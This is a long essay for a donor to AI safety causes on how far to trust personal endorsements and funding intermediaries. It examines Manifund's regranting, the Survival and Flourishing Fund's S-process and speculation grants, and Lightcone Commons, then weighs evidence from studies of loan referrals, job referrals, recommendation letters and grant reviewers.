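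A regrantor can respond to a proposal on Manifund's website or approach somebody who hasn't asked for money. The regrantor then decides on an amount and writes up the reasons, and the money can reach the grantee within a week. Before paying, Manifund checks that the recipient is eligible, which rules out political campaigns, for example. It can veto a grant but says it will "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". Regrantors may fund their own projects, though Manifund examines those grants more closely. These checks concern whether Manifund can properly make the payment, and the regrantor alone judges whether the project is good.

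Manifund's public write-ups make its regrantors easier to judge than almost any other grantmakers. Manifund sends grants that don't suit publication to other funders. Publication also limits what regrantors write, because a regrantor who has doubts about a grantee but funds them anyway is unlikely to publish those doubts.

According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects by early July 2026, an average of about $15,000 per grant. Of that, $2.0 million came from the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and had a budget of $2.1 million. Manifund had advertised grants of $5,000 to $50,000, but 54 of the cycle's 146 grants were under $5,000, and many of these paid for things like a student's trip to a conference. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about two-fifths of the money, so a donor who backs the programme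 for its small, early grants is also funding a few fairly large ones.

### What the regrantors relied on

Some regrantors explain their grants from first-hand experience. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. He said its work had influenced his own research more than almost anything else. Gavin Leech, who gave $97,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, could confirm the director's claim to work far more cheaply than a traditional studio.

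Some funders also cite the opinions of people they trust. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, gave $40,000 to a team working on acausal interactions, in which agents that can't communicate still affect each other's choices by reasoning about what the other will do. Very few people could assess this work. Larsen thought the team included some of the clearest thinkers on the subject, and added that he had "asked several people who I trust a lot in this space" and heard only good things. Their praise should reassure a donor more if they formed their views independently.

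Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor since 2023, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney. No other regrantor contributed. Becker had commented favourably on its founder before, but described his updated view as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues, especially Nate Rush". A donor to the general programme thus trusted Manifund, which trusted Becker, who relied heavily on Rush. Because Becker named Rush, another funder considering Lyptus can contact Rush directly and knows that his opinion is not independent of Becker's.

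Regrantors also follow one another. Manifund recounts that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, funded the research group Timaeus when it was starting out, and that Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money from their own budgets because he had funded and endorsed it. Their published reasons then helped Timaeus when it applied to larger funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund describes both effects as advantages, and they are for a new group, but the three endorsements were not fully independent.

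Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues, in reply to the usual objection that professional grantmakers already do this job full-time, that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible, because almost anyone in the field knows of one or two good projects that nobody has funded, while a professional with a large budget has already funded the obvious ones. The argument also suggests keeping regrantors' budgets small, since their tenth grant should be worse than their first. Manifund's evidence is mainly a handful of past successes that it picked in hindsight.

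Manifund's plans for 2026 depend on how much it raises. With $2 million it could repeat the 2025 programme. With $5 million it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each to start with and another 20 people $50,000 each. Manifund (2026) has also published a list of people it would like as regrantors, not all of whom have agreed. The list includes former regrantors, people at AI laboratories, investors, founders of groups that Manifund funded early, and a college student who knows promising young people.

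### Regranting one's own money

In 2026 Manifund also began to offer regranting to people who supply the budget themselves. Anyone with at least $50,000 to give that year can join, and Manifund is asking laboratory employees, who include many of its best regrantors, to fund part of their own budgets. The donor makes the decisions, and Manifund draws up the agreements and sends the money. It also provides fiscal sponsorship, receiving donations on behalf of people and projects without charitable status. Many wealthy donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, which generally pay only registered charities, so without a sponsor they could not easily use it to fund a new group of three researchers.

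Our donor has exactly enough money to join, and her friend at the laboratory may also have enough from spring 2027. The arrangement would solve their paperwork and make their reasons public, so other people could question them. They would still not know whether they are good at choosing grants, because a self-funded regrantor needs only the money, whereas an ordinary one has at least convinced Manifund or a donor that they choose well.

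### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund consults several people at once. According to Mowshowitz, Jaan Tallinn created it largely so that he would not make the decisions himself and could truthfully tell people that pitching to him was pointless.

At the start of each round, the funders agree on the evaluators, and they keep the final say over the grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The 2025 round had twelve evaluators, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Six covered applications generally, three formed a "Freedom" track, and three formed a "Fairness" track. Shapira (2026) explains in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that the Freedom track is meant to find ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness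 track to find ways to use AI to empower people who have little power. He was an evaluator in the 2026 round, which was to give away $20 million to $40 million.

Each evaluator reads the applications and draws a value curve for every project they assess, showing how much good they think the next dollar would do given the funding the project already has. The curve usually slopes down, because a group's first $50,000 may pay a salary while its tenth $50,000 may pay for a nicer office. The evaluators then meet, argue and redraw their curves. Meanwhile, the funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much money he wants to give on each one's advice before he would rather follow someone else's.

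Software turns the evaluators' curves into grants, without a vote or any need for the evaluators to agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says the algorithm takes the evaluators in turn, each time assigning some money according to that evaluator's own curves.

Suppose three evaluators each direct $100,000, which can go to the three researchers or to an established institute. All three think every dollar to the institute does 5 units of good, however much it receives. One evaluator thinks the first dollar to the researchers would do 10 units of good, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $100,000. The other two think the researchers will achieve nothing.

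The enthusiast's money goes to the researchers until they have $50,000, when her curve has fallen to 5, the same score she gives the institute. Her other $50,000 goes to the institute, along with the $200,000 that her colleagues direct. The researchers receive $50,000 even though two of the three evaluators saw no value in funding them. If the three had averaged their scores, the researchers' first dollar would have scored 3.3, below the institute's 5, and the institute would have received all the money.

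A second enthusiastic evaluator with the same curve would not increase the grant. Both curves reach 5 when the researchers have $50,000, so each evaluator would pay about half and have more left for other things. An applicant therefore gains more from one evaluator who thinks it could use a lot of money well than from being every evaluator's third choice.

The two sceptics can't outvote the enthusiast, but they can try to change her mind in the meetings or hope that the funder reduces the grant at the end. People who share Austin Chen's view of early investing should like this rule, but those who worry more about harmful projects will see it as an example of the unilateralist's curse.

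### How often one group of evaluators was enough

The fund relaxed the rule slightly in 2025 by adding a simulated evaluator whose curves were the average of the other evaluators' curves. The simulated evaluator directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the $34.33 million the fund recommended.

Of the 88 recommendations that the fund listed, 30 came entirely from one track, with nothing from the other two or from the simulated average. One of these was $336,000 for The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, from the three Freedom evaluators. Each track has three to six people, so these figures don't show how often a single person was responsible. Some of the pattern must also reflect specialisation rather than disagreement, because applicants could ask for a particular track, although the fund reports that evaluators often crossed over.

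The amount an evaluator directs isn't fixed in advance. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each, but the three Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million and the three Fairness evaluators $1.8 million. A project's chances therefore depend on which evaluator likes it and how strongly.

These evaluators have little time. In his July 2026 post, thezvi describes a round with more than 200 applications left after an initial filter. The fund expected each evaluator to work about 30 hours, which allows about nine minutes per application, or less once meetings are counted. He spent more than 30 hours and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt short of time. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down", though his overall view of it was positive. Evaluators can't investigate most projects properly in that time, so Tallinn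 is paying largely for what they knew before the round began.

### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first filter is a form of vouching. Before a round, about 40 people whom the fund calls speculators can each make quick grants from a budget funded entirely by Tallinn. An applicant needs one of these speculation grants to be sure that the evaluators will consider it, according to the fund's page *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. The page, dated February 2025, puts the combined budgets at about $20 million and a typical one at $400,000.

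A speculation grant counts towards whatever the evaluators later recommend. If a group has received $50,000 and the evaluators recommend $200,000, it gets another $150,000. If they recommend only $30,000, it gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000. In the 2025 round, groups kept $0.59 million more than the evaluators recommended in this way. One group, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, had received $235,000 from speculators before the evaluators recommended $85,000.

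The fund adjusts speculators' budgets according to how the evaluators rate their grants. In the fund's example, a speculator called Alice has $200,000 and grants $50,000 to an institute, which leaves her $150,000. In the next round, the evaluators judge that the $50,000 did as much good as the best-spent $33,000 in that round. Tallinn has decided to give speculators back three times that amount, so Alice gets $99,000 and has $249,000 to grant. If the evaluators had put the figure at $10,000, she would have got back $30,000 and had $180,000 to grant.

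This is a rare attempt to penalize people for bad vouches. The penalty can come within months because it doesn't depend on what the grantee achieves. Alice gains or loses influence according to what the next group of evaluators thinks, so her surest way to gain it is to predict their taste. Some speculators are also evaluators. Of the nine 2025 evaluators who let the fund publish their names, five appear on its public list of speculators. The fund leaves out an evaluator's own scores when it values her speculation grants, but she still benefits from thinking like her colleagues.

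An evaluator may now admit an application without a speculation grant, provided that it arrived on time and the evaluator assesses it personally. Someone familiar with the fund's rules pointed this out in the comments under the launch post for Lightcone Commons. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the speculation grants, was glad to hear it but said he still wouldn't feel comfortable telling applicants that the grants were optional in any meaningful way.

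### Lightcone Commons: ranking the people as well as the projects

Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform, opens the same process to more funders and lets each of them decide how far to trust each evaluator, as Tallinn did at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A funder might enter an order to follow Alice until her next recommendation is only as good as Bob's, then follow both until their next recommendations are only as good as Carol's. The same order can include projects she wants to fund directly, and she can add her own evaluator.

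When several funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose one funder has $6 million for the round and wants a project to receive $100,000, while another has $2 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone, because only he wants the project to receive more than $100,000. Both pay $75,000 in total, although the larger funder has three times as much to give.

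The rule addresses a common problem in charity, where two funders like the same project and each waits, hoping the other will pay for it. It works only if they are honest, because if the larger funder pretended not to care about the project, the smaller one would pay the whole $150,000. According to thezvi, people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. That may be enough to keep funders honest while they are few and know each other, but it will be harder to rely on if a few hundred newly rich lab employees join.

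Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, of which 3% goes to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they followed. An evaluator who directs $2 million therefore earns $40,000. The fee pays people for serious work that they might otherwise have to fit into their evenings. But it rewards them for being trusted rather than for being right, because they receive it years before anybody knows how the grants turned out. Only their reputations and the risk that funders will drop them in the next round give them an incentive to be right.

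The platform advises funders that they need less time if they already trust an evaluator. A funder who brings an evaluator she trusts can finish in two or three hours. If she doesn't yet trust any of them, Habryka suggests about ten hours to read their evaluations and watch recordings of their debates. If she wants to judge the projects herself, he suggests about fifty hours.

For the first round, Habryka named seven evaluators:

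- Zvi Mowshowitz
- Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- Caleb Parikh, who runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and heads the Long-Term Future Fund
- the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand
- Habryka himself

Katja Grace of AI Impacts is to join in later rounds. Four of the seven (Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky, Soares and Habryka) are also on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of speculators, so a donor who splits her money between the two programmes to avoid depending on one circle would still depend partly on the same people.

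Most of the first round's money was to come from Tallinn, who offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, who planned to give about $5 million. The two funds that Parikh runs were to add about $2 million each.

The platform drops several of the older fund's rules. Applicants don't need a speculation grant first. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, which should help with the nine-minute problem. They don't have to explain their rankings, though funders will presumably trust them less if they don't. Instead of using speculators, a funder can give anybody a budget for immediate grants. If that person advances a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round refills the budget. Neither funders nor evaluators can block a grant that another funder wants to make.

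The platform's staff still have some influence, because they rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. A commenter on the launch post asked whether these ratings would steer money towards the staff's preferences. The question is fair, because evaluators don't have to read every application and will be tempted to start with the five-star ones and stop when they get tired.

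Recommendations were due around 23 October 2026. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided and had published a report on them.

### What each arrangement asks the donor to trust

| Arrangement | Who decides that a project is good | What else the donor has to trust | What she can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's advice | The donor, on the friend's word | That he has seen the work and can judge it | She can question him |
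| A published list | The author | That he had time to look, and that the entry is still current | His reasons and the ties he discloses |
| A Manifund regrantor | One regrantor | Manifund's choice of regrantors, unless she picks her own | Every grant, with its reasons |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund | Whichever evaluators are keenest | Tallinn's choice of evaluators, and the speculators who filter applications | Amounts, broken down by track |
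| Lightcone Commons | The evaluators she ranks | The platform's recruitment and first screening | The applications and most of the evaluations |

The donor can't simply give her $50,000 to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but she can copy its published recommendations. She might be able to join Lightcone Commons, because Habryka sets no strict minimum and mainly asks that a funder have a real chance of giving $50,000 in the coming round.

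The more formal arrangements still depend on personal trust. The donor has to judge an evaluator, whereas with the friend's advice she had to judge a founder. Judging an evaluator can be easier, because one such as Becker or Mowshowitz has a public record, while the three researchers have none, and because one good choice covers many grants. But the record rarely shows what became of the projects the evaluator turned down.

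If she has no particular project in mind, the best use of a few hours seems to be adding to the budget of a named regrantor whose past grants she has read. It costs her about 5%, and she can see where the money goes. If she has one discerning friend who knows one new group well, nobody in these programmes is likely to know more about it than he does, so she would do better to ask him harder questions.

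## How well do personal endorsements predict good work?

The friend who endorses 60% of good groups and 15% of the rest is a made-up example. To measure a real person's endorsement rates, we would need a list of everyone they had considered, including those they declined to endorse, and a way to tell some years later who had done good work. No AI safety funder seems to have published anything like that. The available evidence is one programme's account of its own best grants, one outsider's review from 2021, and much better studies from other fields, where outcomes are easier to observe.

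### Manifund's best grant

Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, the research group mentioned earlier as a case of regrantors following one another. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues for a six-month project on developmental interpretability, an approach to understanding AI models by studying how structure forms inside them during training.

Timaeus's funding grew quickly after that, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made it two grants totalling $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation that works on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far.

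The first grant is a good example of a vouch based on private information. Evan Hubinger, who gave the most, had mentored Hoogland in the MATS programme. Richardson points out in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) that any donor could find out that Hubinger was an expert, but only Hubinger knew what Hoogland was like to work with. Richardson had just joined Manifund's staff when he wrote the review, which he calls a set of low-confidence opinions.

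Unlike most such accounts, *Reviewing AI safety regranting* also looks at the research itself. The project was meant to find out whether the approach was worth pursuing, and Richardson thinks it has shown that it is. By 2025 the group and its collaborators had published numerous papers and given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. But Richardson says he isn't well placed to judge the idea from the inside, and his check on the original endorsement relies partly on other endorsements. An earlier draft mentions that the researchers Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth had also endorsed the idea, and says it makes sense to give weight to their judgement.

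### What does a 53-fold return measure?

Manifund estimates what Timaeus's first donors would have earned if they had been investing in a start-up. Donors gave Timaeus a total of $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, which is $32 million, or about 53 times what donors gave. By this estimate, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund reports as its total regranting budget to date, so Manifund argues that this one grant has paid for the entire programme.

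The 20% is a guess that Manifund intends to be cautious. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK government's AI Security Institute, but Manifund says Geoffrey Irving may deserve a lot of the credit. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grantee as a new organisation led by Irving.

Some of the $160 million is also uncertain. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The result changes a good deal with such details:

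| Assumptions | Return | What Manifund's $143,000 has become |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own: 20% credit, all $160 million | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| 20% credit, only the $108 million base | 36 times | $5.2 million |
| 10% credit, all $160 million | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| 50% credit, all $160 million | 133 times | $19.1 million |
| 20% credit, all $160 million, early shares diluted | 39 times | $5.6 million |

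The last row corrects for dilution, which reduces early investors' stakes in real start-ups. Manifund assumes that Timaeus "sold" the same share of its impact every year. If a company sells a tenth of itself in new shares in each of the next three years, its first investors keep 73% of their original stake (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so their return is lower.

None of these corrections turns a good investment into a bad one. The more serious problem is that the calculation treats somebody else's spending as a return. An investor who sells shares at 53 times the purchase price receives the money, whereas the $160 million is what Coefficient Giving has agreed to spend in the hope of making AI safer. If Resolution spends all of it and achieves nothing, the calculated return will still be 53-fold.

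Later funding is some evidence of good work, because by 2026 Coefficient Giving had three years of the group's work to look at, which Hubinger didn't have in 2023. But the decision to fund is still an opinion about what the group will achieve, and it took six weeks from the first conversation to the confirmed grant.

The first endorsement may also have influenced later funders' opinions. Hoogland told Richardson he was "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support had played a significant role in getting money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. That helps the grantee, but it makes later funding a poor test of whether the regrantors chose well.

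Suppose larger funders normally support 10% of new groups, but 30% of those publicly endorsed by somebody they respect. If a regrantor they respect picks 20 new groups at random and endorses them, about six will raise more money, compared with about two if nobody had endorsed them. His record will look three times as good as chance, even though he knew nothing about the groups.

It is also unclear how much difference the first grant made. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found other money anyway, and that Manifund helped by letting it start several months sooner and with less financial worry. If there was a 10% chance that the group would never have started without the grant, Manifund's share of the $7.6 million falls to $760,000, before adding anything for the months saved. That is still five times what the regrantors gave, but no longer enough to cover the cost of the whole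 programme.

### The other successes, and the grants that fitted less well

Manifund lists five more successes in its 2026 review, which it published while raising money for that year's regranting. Some of them began with very small grants. Joel Becker paid Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on whether AI systems could be conscious, when Long would otherwise have been applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The website Neuronpedia received its first $2,500 from regrantors, and developers at DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools for looking inside AI models.

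Other grants were larger or came later. Apollo Research received $335,000 in 2023, but it had already raised $2 million elsewhere, and Manifund finds that example less exciting.

Manifund chose the six regrants by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank Manifund's past regrants in hindsight, then taking the first five and the eighth. Manifund argues that giving is "hits-based", meaning that a few great successes produce most of the value, so "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program."

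If one grant did more good than the whole programme cost, and none of the others did serious harm, then the programme was worth it however many grants came to nothing. But that doesn't show that the regrantors can tell good projects from bad ones, because judging that requires knowing about the failures too.

The six successes received about $740,000, roughly a seventh of what Manifund's regrantors had given by July 2026. They make up about 3% of the 201 projects, although many of the others are too recent to judge. If 3% of all new AI safety projects do this well, the regrantors did no better than chance, but if only 0.5% do, they chose very well. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because nobody has followed up the projects that regrantors considered and decided not to fund.

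Richardson's 2025 review also names three grants that he thought fitted the programme less well:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a new AI benchmark. The proposal was confidential, so other funders could learn little from it, and Richardson worried that the benchmark might help companies build more capable models.
- Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to a publication that the centre was launching and that he now edits. Richardson thought that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's own work could simply have given to the centre.
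- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a group working on risk management, whose leaders Richardson thought were inexperienced for how fast it was growing. Gleave stood by the grant. He said that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups in the European Union to have gained any traction, and that it couldn't take money from the largest funder.

None of these is a report of failure. Austin Chen added in a note that the grants weren't bad as such, and that some of the recipients were amazing and deserved more. He complained that the grants didn't make use of regranting's strengths. He saw a pattern of a single, extremely busy regrantor giving large sums to established organisations.

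The pattern doesn't predict much so far. Hendrycks objected to his place on the list and said that an earlier grant of his had similar characteristics and had had more time to show results. That grant was $190,000 for a set of 3,600 questions that test AI models for hazardous knowledge, and in 2026 Manifund named it among its six successes. A year was enough to show that a grant with at least one of the warning signs could succeed in Manifund's view.

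Neither review mentions a regrant that produced nothing. With grants this early and speculative there must be some, and a donor judging the regrantors' reliability would learn more from ten of those than from another success.

### An outsider's review from 2021

The closest thing to an independent test is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). Sempere looked up what had become of the people the fund supported in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, who had by then had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 by how they had done against expectations.

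| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he found partly disappointing but thought might be right for a fund that takes risks. His table shows a slightly better result, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%) doing at least as well as expected. If the six grants in the last row, which received more than a third of the money, all turned out well, the figure would be 74%.

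He worked alone and searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two online forums. At first he was inclined to count grantees with no online results as failures, but when he followed up on some of them, he found that several had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. A donor who looks up a past grantee and finds nothing may likewise be missing work that exists.

Even the clear successes are hard to interpret. The fund had given Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, and the average views on his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this as better than expected, but he couldn't tell whether the videos had produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he considered the important question. He rated a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow as meeting expectations, based mostly on the word of the man who ran it.

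The review provides limited evidence about vouching. The fund chose the April 2019 grants through "independent voting and consensus discussion", according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), so Sempere was judging a committee's choices. He also kept his assessments of individual grantees private, apart from these two examples, because he thought publishing them might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. His most useful observation for a donor is that grantees who had already done the sort of work they were proposing seemed to do significantly better, though he gives no figures. If this holds in general, a donor can learn a good deal from the work an applicant has already done for little or no money, without asking anyone for an opinion.

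### Has anyone done better since?

There seems to be no newer independent review of that size. In *Review of past grants*, a forum user went through the database of EA Funds, which then ran the Long-Term Future Fund. The user picked out a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about why an AI system might resist being switched off. Almost two years later there was no trace of the game. The user claimed to have found numerous other cases, many of them worse, but didn't list them, so readers can't tell how typical this one was.

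The grant's main evaluator replied that it looked bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it again. He called this the normal result of funding almost any entrepreneurial project so early, and said he had wasted many years of engineering time on his own projects, which his successes had more than made up for. Another commenter found in 2022 that EA Funds had received about $50 million and never published an assessment of what its grants achieved. When shown Sempere's review, the commenter was pleased but thought that two dozen grants from one fund didn't change the overall situation much. Someone else suggested spending 2% of the fund's money on an outside evaluator, and estimated that this would pay for a competent review of three years of grants for about $60,000.

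Reviews are scarce outside this fund too. Ryan Kidd, one of the four regrantors who funded Timaeus, wrote on Manifund's website that he knew of very little public analysis of what AI safety organisations had achieved and wanted to see more. He also disclosed that his future as a regrantor probably depended on how well the projects he funded did. Even GiveWell only began to evaluate its past grants systematically in 2025, according to *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*.

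Money and effort would not solve the whole problem, because people can know exactly what a grantee produced and still disagree about whether it did any good. In the discussion about the video game, one commenter brought up a popular game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days, but he knew of nobody who had gone to work on AI safety because of it. The evaluator said he knew several people who had found safety ideas through it, and guessed it had been worth over $100,000.

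Scott Alexander has the same difficulty with his own grants, which cover many subjects besides AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he asks former grantees how things went and publishes their answers, although some never reply. One project produced a published paper on whether the public accepts medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Alexander thinks the paper is great and assumes it will have some effect, because the people behind it have generally proved to be smart. He still finds that effect hard to measure, even though he knows exactly what they produced. Another grantee reported progress in turning ordinary cells into egg and sperm cells, but the only evaluator Alexander trusted to understand the report had recently started a competing company.

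### Lending: knowledge or pressure?

In other fields, researchers have been able to compare endorsements with results. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) explains that applicants know things about their own quality that the funder doesn't, and that the funder can't see everything they do with the money. Someone who vouches for an applicant might help with either problem, by knowing how good the applicant is or by making sure the applicant behaves well.

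Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015) separated these two effects in *Referrals*, an experiment with a small-loans company in South Africa. The company offered its clients a bonus of 100 rand, about $12, for referring a friend. Half of the clients would get the bonus if the friend repaid the loan, and the other half if the company approved it. After approving the loans, the company told half of each group, without prior warning, that their terms had changed. The clients in the first group whose terms changed would now get the bonus whether or not the friend repaid, and those in the second group would get it only if the friend repaid.

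This allows two clean comparisons. The first is between clients who chose a friend expecting to be paid if the friend repaid a loan and clients who expected to be paid if the loan was approved. If the first group knew who was reliable, their friends should have repaid more often even after the bonus no longer depended on repayment. The researchers found no evidence that they did. The second comparison is between clients who chose under the same terms but later had different stakes in repayment. Giving the client a $12 stake cut the default rate by about 10 percentage points, from about 20%. The clients' friends were apparently no more reliable than other borrowers, but they repaid more often when someone they knew was pressing them to.

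The experiment covered only a few hundred borrowers, so it could have missed a modest effect of the clients' knowledge. The company had also done its own credit checks, so the experiment could measure only what clients knew beyond those checks.

Still, it should worry the donor with $50,000, who relies on her friend only for what he knows. Once she has paid, he has no stake in whether the three researchers do well, except perhaps some embarrassment if they don't. Even if he had a stake, he could press them to work hard and answer emails, but he couldn't give them a better research idea. Repaying a small loan depends mostly on willingness and cash, whereas research can fail even when everybody tries their best.

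### Hiring: who can spot ability?

In *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, Beaman and Magruder (2012) found that some people know which of their acquaintances are capable. They hired men in Kolkata for a short task, arranging coloured pieces according to logical rules, and then asked them to bring somebody they knew for the same work. Some of the men received a fixed fee for the referral, while others received a fee that depended on how well the person they brought performed.

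When their pay depended on how well the people they brought performed, men who had done well at the task brought people who also did well, but men who had done badly did not, whatever they stood to earn. Men paid this way were also less likely to bring a relative and more likely to bring a co-worker.

Both results are useful to AI safety donors. People who could do the work themselves are more likely to recognise others who can, which is a reason to ask researchers about other researchers. But someone who knows several able people may still recommend a cousin if he gains nothing by choosing well. Most vouches in AI safety resemble the fixed-fee referrals, including those that earn Lightcone Commons evaluators their 2%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators are closer to the other group, but their budgets depend on other people's opinions, whereas the researchers in Kolkata could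 score the task on the spot.

Beaman and Magruder studied only one day's work. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) used personnel records from nine large companies in the call-centre, haulage and technology industries. Referred workers were about as productive as others on most measures, but they were noticeably less likely to quit. Referred lorry drivers also had fewer accidents, and referred technology workers produced more patents, both rare but important outcomes.

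The patent finding is the most encouraging one for AI safety, where a few rare successes may matter more than average output. But an employee who recommends a bad colleague has to work with him afterwards, while a friend who recommends someone to a donor usually doesn't. The companies also interviewed everyone they hired, so the study can't show how the referred applicants would have done if a referral had been enough to get the job.

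### Recommendation letters

Letters of recommendation are closer to the endorsements most donors get, because the writer usually likes the applicant and faces no penalty for being wrong. Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones (2014) combined earlier studies of letters to universities in *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions*. The letters weakly predicted students' later performance. They were most useful for predicting who would finish their degree, where they improved somewhat on predictions from grades and test scores alone. This is plausible because finishing a degree depends a lot on persistence, and a teacher may have seen whether a student persists.

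A weak correlation improves decisions only slightly. A correlation of 1 means that recommendation letters rank students perfectly, and 0 means that they are worthless. Suppose the correlation is 0.2, and that both letters and performance follow a bell curve. Someone who chooses between two students by picking the one with the stronger letter will then pick the better student 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

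On the same scale, the invented numbers imply a correlation of about 0.42 between the friend's endorsement and a group's quality, which is generous. If the correlation were only 0.2, and he still endorsed 24 groups out of 100, about 8 of them would be good. His endorsement would then raise the chance that a group is good from 20% to 34%, not to the 50% the donor had been counting on.

A friend who speaks frankly on the phone may well predict good work better than a letter does. Applicants choose who writes their letters, and most letters are full of praise, so a reader learns little from them. Studies of letters also tend to follow students who were admitted, which hides some of the difference between strong and weak applicants. But 34% is a more cautious starting point when the donor knows little about the person vouching.

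### Reviewers who know the work and favour it

The people who best understand a science funding proposal often work on the same topic and would like to see more work on it. Carnehl and colleagues recall that when Galileo asked the Grand Duke of Tuscany for a post, he assured the Duke that with his help the Duke wouldn't waste money on other men's inventions or miss any good ones. Galileo was surely the best judge available, but he was also asking for money from the same funds.

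Danielle Li (2017) measured both expertise and bias in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, a study of roughly 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of scientists judge proposals. She counted how many committee members had cited an applicant's earlier work, as a sign that they were close to it. Permanent and temporary members were similar scientists, but the temporary ones had less influence over the decision. Li could therefore compare applicants who were equally well connected but whose connections had different amounts of influence.

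To separate favouritism from knowledge, Li also had to estimate the quality of every proposal, including those the committees rejected. She matched the proposals with later publications and their citation counts. She could do this for rejected proposals too because applicants for these grants have usually done part of the work before they apply, and often publish it even if they get no money.

The influential reviewers were biased, since applicants whose work they had cited were more likely to get funding than equally good applicants without such connections. But they were also better at telling good proposals from bad ones in their own area. Their knowledge helped the funding decisions slightly more than their bias hurt them, and Li concludes that replacing them with impartial strangers could make the decisions worse.

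This is the best evidence available for listening to people who are close to an applicant, despite the conflicts of interest that Linch described. But the margin was small, and the committees had several safeguards that a donor on the phone lacks. A reviewer who favoured his own area had to persuade colleagues who didn't share his enthusiasm. The institutes also exclude close collaborators and people from the applicant's own institution, so Li's reviewers were mostly close to the work rather than to the person, whereas the donor's friend used to share an office with the founder.

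Li could also count publications and citations, a crude measure of good science, but the same one for every applicant. In AI safety, an applicant can publish a lot without making any system safer. The few people who could judge the finished work also tend to be the people who vouched for it, or their colleagues.

All this suggests that the donor should lower her estimate from 50% to perhaps somewhere in the thirties, unless her friend has done similar research himself and has seen the founder do it. The endorsement may still be enough to justify a grant, and the phone call to get it was free. At 35%, she would spend an average of about $143,000 in grants for each good group she funded, compared with $250,000 if she picked groups without asking anyone.

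## Who is left out when money follows acquaintance?

Phoning a friend for recommendations is free, but it only helps the donor find people her friend knows. Suppose three researchers in Bangalore are as able as the three he recommended and have the same plan, but have never met anyone who works at an AI laboratory. The donor never considers them because she never hears of them.

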